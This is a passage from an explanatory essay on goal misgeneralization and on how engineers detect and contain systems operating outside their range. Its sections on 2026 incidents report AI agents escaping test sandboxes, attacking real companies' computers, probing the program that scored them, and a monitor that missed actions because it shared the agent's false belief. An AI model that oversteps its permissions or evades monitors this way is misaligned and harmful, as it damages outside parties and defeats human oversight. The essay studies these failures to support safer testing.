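A robot trained to carry cups may drop them on an unfamiliar floor because its skill fails outside the conditions it was trained for. It may also carry them perfectly to the wrong room because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Making the robot steadier solves the first problem, but it also means more cups reach the wrong room.

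Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The levels varied, so the agent had to learn to run and jump in general rather than memorise a route.

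The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same rewards, so the rewards did not favor the goal the researchers intended. They called this failure *goal misgeneralization*. It became much rarer when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

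Shah, Varma and colleagues described a similar mistake by a language model in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They showed DeepMind's model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask for the unknowns before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as what 6 was.

The 2026 incidents resemble CoinRun in that two different rules, "attack anything that might hold the flag" and "attack only what the testers own", lead to the same actions in a sealed exercise and differ only when the model can reach computers outside it. Anthropic found a related pattern in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated. The website or application was in fact simulated, so the model could not learn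 from these episodes what happens when that justification is false.

But the CoinRun agent could see the coin, whereas Anthropic had given its models false information about where they were. A model with a good goal can do harm if somebody misleads it in this way. The replays suggest that the false information explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, since it mostly held back once it had evidence that it lacked permission. It explains less of what Mythos 5 did, since that model usually acted the same way even when it wrote something different.

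Training can also reward the wrong behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could solve by cheating. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's July incident, this model attacked the imitation of the outside company in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. As in CoinRun, the habit carried over to a situation that was not in the training, although CoinRun's rewards were correct.

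### A false picture shared by developers and agents

Safety engineers describe errors like these in terms of a *controller*, a person or machine that keeps a process within safe limits by acting on it and observing the results. The controller chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the state of the process. A thermostat's process model is a single number, the temperature at its sensor. If the sensor hangs above a radiator, the thermostat turns the heating off while the room is still cold, even though no part of it is broken.

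Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this approach to people in charge of systems that contain AI. They point out that such a system can cause harm even when every component behaves as intended. A controller can go wrong by failing to act when it should, or by acting when it shouldn't, at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time.

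In Anthropic's tests, the people in charge failed to stop any of the seven runs, each of which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In their process model, the test was sealed, so an agent attacking computers seemed to be doing what it should. Barrett and colleagues leave automated controllers out of their study, but the idea of a process model applies to the agents too. The process they acted on was a network of computers, and most of them wrongly assumed, as the staff did, that it was sealed.

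The staff had supplied the agents' understanding of their environment in the prompt, so it was not an independent check. If Anthropic had told the models nothing about the internet, they might have been more likely to notice that they had access to it. Once online, the models did come across evidence against what they had been told, while the staff generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the records afterwards.

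More checking of the same kind might not have caught the worst case. Anthropic later ran the Mythos 5 record through one of its monitoring programs, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. This was a common-mode failure, because the monitor had relied on the same false assumption as the agent.

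### Breaches in other tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

People who studied the attack disagree about its purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer and commentator, wrote that the model was trying to get the solutions to the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers. On either reading, the OpenAI agents had shifted their attention from the exercise to the test itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had still been trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursuing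 goals of their own. METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone.

Meta and Google also reported breaches in tests run by an outside contractor. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute provide a more useful comparison because the institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain what they did. The institute reported unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In August, Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5 was the model involved in the incident the institute had reported.

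### Faulty set-up or faulty judgement

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Irregular took a similar view of its own part. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also maintained that a full test of a model's hacking ability requires internet access. By September, Anthropic was also blaming the models, citing their biased reasoning about evidence and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

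A sealed test would have prevented all four incidents, but the set-up does not fully explain them, because different models behaved differently in the same set-up. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. These figures are probably too high, because the program running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they concluded that the exercise was a simulation. Neither problem easily explains such a large gap between models.

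Anthropic's choice of training may partly explain Mythos 5's behavior. The company trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded the model only if it accepted that it could not finish. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on tasks with legitimate obstacles reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best.

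Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models did the damage. METR agreed in September to investigate independently, with access to the records and to staff. Its report of 5 November on Anthropic's use of AI in research is a separate piece of work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Whichever cause mattered more, a company can't safely depend on the model to detect that a test environment isn't sealed. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck argued that the network has to enforce permission, rather than leaving it to "the model's read of its situation". Anthropic's changes address both causes. It paused outside partners' tests until they agreed to new rules, which require them to check the seal before every test and to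 confirm that the exercise has a solution. A monitoring program now blocks an agent that tries to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also expanded the training on impossible tasks.

The new rules also change the wording of the prompts. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which became false when the connection was left open. Because the new sentence is an instruction rather than a claim about the test, it still applies if somebody makes the same mistake again.

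## Detecting and containing operation outside the range

Engineers have more general ways to prepare for a broken condition than rewording a model's instructions, though these methods rely on conditions too. They can make a program check the condition, search in advance for inputs that defeat the program, flag unfamiliar inputs, let a model decline to answer, or limit the harm a wrong action can do.

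### Checking conditions while a program runs

Binary search relies on a sorted list. Searching a billion entries takes about thirty comparisons, but confirming that they are in order takes almost a billion, so a program that did the full check before every search would be no faster than one that read the whole list.

A faster check detects some unsorted lists, but not all, by comparing each entry the program reads with those it has already read. In the list 9, 2, 5, 1, 7, a binary search for 9 reads 5 and then, further right, 1. Those two entries are out of order, so the program can stop with an error instead of reporting that 9 is absent. But in the list 1, 9, 5, 6, 7, the same search reads 5, 6 and 7, which are in order, so the program still reports that 9 is absent.

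*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends monitoring whether design assumptions still hold and deciding in advance how to respond to an alert. The response matters as much as the check. For example, Cloudflare's size check worked correctly in November 2025, but the code that received the error crashed.

A check on the operational design domain can also miss gaps in a trained model. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. Checking the car's location would guard against Chinese signs, which are outside the detector's domain. But the detector may still fail to recognise a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, if the training data contained only a few examples of it.

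Another kind of monitor compares new data with old data and raises an alarm when the distribution changes. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, object that such tests flag harmless changes, while a small change can do a lot of damage. One of their examples is a boundary that divides the work evenly between two police districts. Suppose the west and east districts each have 100 calls a day. If both rise to 200, the data have changed greatly, but the boundary still divides the work evenly. If instead 40 calls move from west to east, the total stays the same, but the boundary now splits the calls 60 to 140.

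Their method tests the decision instead of the data:

gap = expected cost of the current decision − lowest expected cost of any decision

The method raises an alarm only when there is good statistical evidence that the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. In experiments, it separated harmful from harmless changes more reliably than tests that ignored the decision. But it assumes the original decision was the best one for the old data. Its users must also know the form of the cost function, though not how much weight the planner gave to each goal.

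### Searching for inputs that defeat a heuristic

Cloud companies must choose which links carry the traffic between their data centres. Computing the best routes for a large network can take too long, so they use heuristics. One of these, demand pinning, sends every small demand along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the large demands in the capacity that remains. It works well if the small demands do not use up capacity on links that the large ones need.

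Suppose one-way links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a longer route from A to C through D and E can also carry 100. The demands are 50 units from A to C, 100 from A to B and 100 from B to C. The rule classes the 50-unit demand as small and sends it through B. That leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units in total. If the small demand had gone through D and E, the network could have carried all 250.

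*MetaEase* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, USENIX NSDI 2026) presents a program that uses a heuristic's source code to find inputs on which the heuristic performs poorly. With an older tool, MetaOpt, an expert must first spend one or two days rewriting the heuristic as a mathematical model. According to *MetaEase*, Microsoft once used a traffic heuristic that fell 30 percent short of the best result on some inputs. A company in that position must build 30 percent more capacity, drop 30 percent of the demand, or recognise the bad inputs and switch to another heuristic.

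MetaEase looks for the input I with the largest gap:

gap(I) = best possible result on I − heuristic's result on I

It first finds one input for each path through the heuristic's code, because the heuristic usually treats inputs on the same path alike. From each input, it moves in small steps in the direction that widens the gap between the heuristic's result and the best possible one. To find that direction, it runs the heuristic on 100 nearby inputs and fits a smooth curve to the results. It then estimates how the best possible result would change, without solving that problem again from scratch. It keeps each search on a single code path because the heuristic's result can jump where the path changes, such as at the size limit for a small demand.

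The search's results depend heavily on where it starts. In a small example, an ordinary search ran for 20 minutes from each of four random inputs and found no gap. It found a large gap in five minutes when it started from a carefully chosen input. MetaEase did better than search methods that ignore the code in 22 of 25 experiments.

MetaEase tested heuristics including DOTE, a neural network that routes traffic and had reached 99.95 percent accuracy in testing. MetaEase found an input on which DOTE fell short of the best result by 73 percent of the traffic network's total link capacity. Even random search found a shortfall of 63 percent. As with KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, DOTE's test accuracy did not show how badly it could fail.

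*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023), which introduced MetaOpt, tested whether such inputs also occur in realistic traffic by restricting the search to it. The gaps shrank by less than 1 percent for demand pinning and one other heuristic. The paper also used patterns in the bad inputs to design better heuristics.

*Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) proposes describing whole groups of inputs on which a heuristic performs poorly and explaining why it does. For example, first-fit packing puts each item in the first bin with enough room. If items of size 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 arrive in that order and each bin holds 1, the rule puts the two small items together and needs three bins, although two would do. Given an explanation such as "small items arrive before large ones that they could have shared a bin with", engineers can check for that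 pattern while the heuristic is in use.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a heuristic is safe. MetaEase cannot guarantee that it has found the worst input, and on one large network the gap it found for the POP heuristic was only 65 percent as large as the one MetaOpt had found. It also needs numerical inputs and a definition of the best possible result, which are easier to provide for network traffic than for a conversation or a street scene.

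### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score that estimates how closely it resembles the model's training data, and flags inputs that score too low. This avoids having to check the conditions a trained model depends on one by one, which a program cannot do because they are unwritten.

The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier computes a number z for each class and converts these numbers to probabilities:

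pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score is the largest of these probabilities. If the numbers for three classes are 5, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 0.94. If they are 2, 1 and 1, it is 0.58, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 flags the input. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the numbers, so −5, −8 and −9 also give 0.94, even though none of the classes fits well.

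Another common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal description of an input is from the average for the nearest class. It takes account of how much members of that class normally vary. For two features that vary independently, the formula is:

d² = ((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the input's features, m₁ and m₂ are the class averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose the averages are 10 and 5 and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. An input with features 14 and 5 is at distance 2. An input with features 10 and 7 is at distance 4, because the second feature hardly ever varies that much. The method works only if the network computes different features for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. A network trained to separate 1,000 classes may ignore the properties that would distinguish a new one.

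Inputs outside a classifier's range can be hard to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) studied ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found 655 validation images that belong to none of the classes but had been labelled as if they did. For example, a fish called a Denison barb was labelled "electric ray". The researchers tried 21 detectors with each of eight trained classifiers, and set every threshold so that the detector accepted 95 percent of the images that did belong. The best combination still accepted 64.4 percent of those that did not.

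These images are unusually difficult because people had already mistaken them for members of the classes. On another recent benchmark, the best detectors' error rate was about a quarter as high. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance did best for six of the eight classifiers, but the confidence score did better on other image collections in *RankOOD* (2025), with an average error rate of 42 percent compared with 55 percent for the Mahalanobis distance. The best detector depends partly on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which engineers often do not know beforehand.

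Theoretical results point to the same difficulty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that must hold for a learner with enough examples to get close to the best possible detector. They also prove that in several settings no learner can do so.

An invented example shows why more training data may not help. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs in use will come from outside that distribution. In one world, the outside inputs lie between 2 and 3, so a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 1 makes no mistakes. In another, they lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and the best detector rejects that interval and is wrong about only 5 percent of all inputs. As in Zhilin Zhao's argument about two worlds, the learner produces the same detector in both because the training data are the same.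 A detector that accepts the interval is wrong about half of all inputs in the second world, while one that rejects it makes needless mistakes in the first.

Fang and colleagues pointed out that some of the assumptions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Roughly, the weaker definition lets the number of examples needed depend on the situation, instead of requiring one number that is enough for every situation. Engineers who do not know their situation may therefore not know when they have enough examples.

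### False alarms when outside cases are rare

As with the sepsis alarm, most of a detector's alarms can be false when real cases are rare. Let r be the share of inputs that come from outside the range, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

P(outside | alarm) = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

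In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, the best detector flagged 35.6 percent of the 655 outside images (about 233) and 5 percent of the 48,365 ordinary ones (about 2,418). Only about one alarm in eleven was correct, even though outside images made up more than 1 percent of the total.

Now suppose that only one input in 10,000 comes from outside the range. Out of a million inputs, 100 do, and the detector finds about 36 of them. It also raises 49,995 false alarms, about 1,400 for every correct one. Even if it caught all 100, 499 of every 500 alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct while the detector still caught 36 outside inputs, it could raise a false alarm on only about one in 28,000 ordinary inputs. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more outside inputs.

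A change in many inputs at once is much easier to detect than a change in one. In an ordinary batch of 1,000 images, this detector would raise about 50 alarms, and the number would usually fall between 36 and 64. If a fifth of the images came from outside the range, it would raise about 111. An engineer could then be confident that something had changed without knowing which alarms were correct. This calculation assumes that outside inputs resemble those in the test and that the images are independent, but successive frames from one camera are not independent.

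### Models that decline to answer

A model can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. We can describe such a model by its coverage, which is the share of requests it answers, and its precision, which is the share of those answers that are correct.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many examples it takes to certify a gate's precision. If the target is 90 percent, the true error rate must be at most 10 percent. The test calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly 10 percent, and certifies the gate only if that probability is below a threshold such as 5 percent. With no errors, 29 examples are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. With one error, it takes 46.

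The number of answers needed grows quickly as the true error rate approaches the limit. If the true rate is 5 percent, a gate needs 179 answers for an 80 percent chance of passing. A company that wants separate certificates for 50 groups of requests needs 450 answers for each group. If the true rate is 9 percent, it needs 13,407 for each, or about 670,000 in total. Certifying only the average takes far fewer answers, but could hide a group for which the gate is unsafe.

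Priye and colleagues also tested a gate on an AI model that calls other programs. With a precision target of 80 percent, the gate let the model act on 79 percent of requests, but with a target of 90 percent, it let the model act on only 17 percent. The test covered one model making single calls, so the results do not describe agents in general, but they show that a modest increase in safety can make a system much less useful.

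A certificate also depends on future requests resembling those in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate answers 80 percent of the requests it was built for, and 95 percent of those answers are correct. It also answers 40 percent of out-of-scope requests, when it should abstain from all of them. If out-of-scope requests make up 6.25 percent of the total, the gate's precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is about 92 percent. If they rise to 30 percent, its precision falls to about 78 percent, although it treats each kind of request as before.

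Priye and colleagues measured a similar fall in a system that sorts requests by what the user wants. When 30 percent of requests were out of scope, a gate set up for the old mix had 75.3 percent precision. They corrected the gate by giving more weight to out-of-scope examples. Using the exact proportions of in-scope and out-of-scope requests raised precision to 93.5 percent, but the gate answered 45.5 percent of requests. When they had to estimate the proportions, precision was 86.7 percent and the gate answered 68.7 percent of requests.

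A concept shift, in which the right answer to the same request changes, is harder to detect. Suppose a bank's program sends the message "I lost my card" to the cards department, and the bank then makes its fraud team responsible for lost cards. Customers write the same messages as before, so no test on the messages can reveal the change. The bank can detect it only with information about where each message should now go.

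To imitate such a shift, Priye and colleagues turned some confident, correct answers into errors. When the shift affected 5 percent, new labelled examples restored precision to 91.3 percent but left coverage at 51.7 percent. When it affected 10 percent, the gate could not pass the test and stopped answering. They also tried a monitor that had true answers for 5 percent of the traffic. Its reported detection rate for a 2.5 percent shift was only 11.3 percent within 2,000 probes, which probably means it raised an alarm in 11.3 percent of the runs.

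Small shifts are hard to detect quickly because chance produces changes of the same size. If the error rate rises from 5 to 7.5 percent, staff who check 100 answers will find 2.5 more errors on average. A batch can easily contain that many extra errors at the old rate, so staff need to check more answers, and the system keeps giving wrong answers while they do.

### Limiting the harm

Containment can help even when nobody has detected the problem. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly. A small decision program monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

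Suppose a learned program drives a car at 20 metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake. If the brakes reduce the speed by 5 metres a second every second, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the decision program checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. The decision program should therefore hand over control before an obstacle is closer than 42 metres plus a margin for sensor errors and braking delays. It can do this without identifying why the learned program failed to slow down.

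This guarantee depends on the brakes and the sensors. On ice, the car might slow by only 1 metre per second each second and need 200 metres to stop, so a decision program set to 42 metres would act far too late. Stopping also has to be safe, and it was not for the Waymo cars that waited in intersections during the blackout.

A rate limit gives people time to intervene. If a clean-up program can delete at most 20 records a minute and staff take 30 minutes to notice a mistake and stop the program, it can delete no more than 600 records. Circuit breakers on stock exchanges also give traders time. A rate limit works only if the harm builds up gradually. It would not have helped DynamoDB, because deleting a single plan was enough to remove every address. A rate limit can also slow an urgent repair.

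In a staged release, engineers first send a change to a small share of machines or users. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a first stage that handles 30,000 independent requests has a 95 percent chance of triggering it at least once. Engineers or monitoring software must then notice the fault, which is easier for a crash than for a wrong answer. The first stage must also resemble the later ones. A trial with ten robotaxis, however long it lasted, would not show that a larger fleet could overload 40 remote agents during a blackout.

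### Whether a guard can be more reliable than what it guards

One objection to all these methods is that a guard is another procedure that works only under certain conditions. A second guard could check the first, but it would have conditions too. Guards can also cause failures. Ariane 5's guidance units shut down because their error handling worked as specified, and one of Cloudflare's kill switches caused an outage.

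A guard can be much simpler than the system it protects. A car's braking guard relies on the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and how well the brakes work. Engineers can test these on a track, in rain and on ice, but they cannot list everything a learned driving program relies on. A rate limit on deletions is even simpler than the braking guard.

This reply works for those guards, but not for every guard. An out-of-distribution detector often uses the same network as the classifier it is supposed to check. If that network has learned to ignore the difference between two fish, both the classifier and the detector will probably miss it. The monitor that Anthropic ran on the Mythos 5 record also used a language model, and it accepted the agent's false belief that the targets were simulated.

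A guard that misses one in 100 of a program's dangerous mistakes still makes them 100 times rarer, so it does not have to be perfect or be backed by an endless series of other guards. It misses more if it shares the main system's errors, as one language model checking another may, so it should rely on different information.

Even a simple safeguard can depend on hidden assumptions. Blocking an AI agent's internet access is simpler than judging its intentions, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw. A limit on how fast agents can send data, or a person who can cut the connection, could still reduce the harm after such an escape.

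The response to an alarm also affects whether a guard is worth having. A detector with 1,400 false alarms for every correct one would be useless if each alarm stopped a car in traffic. It could still be useful if each alarm only saved an image for engineers to examine later, provided they had time to review enough of them.
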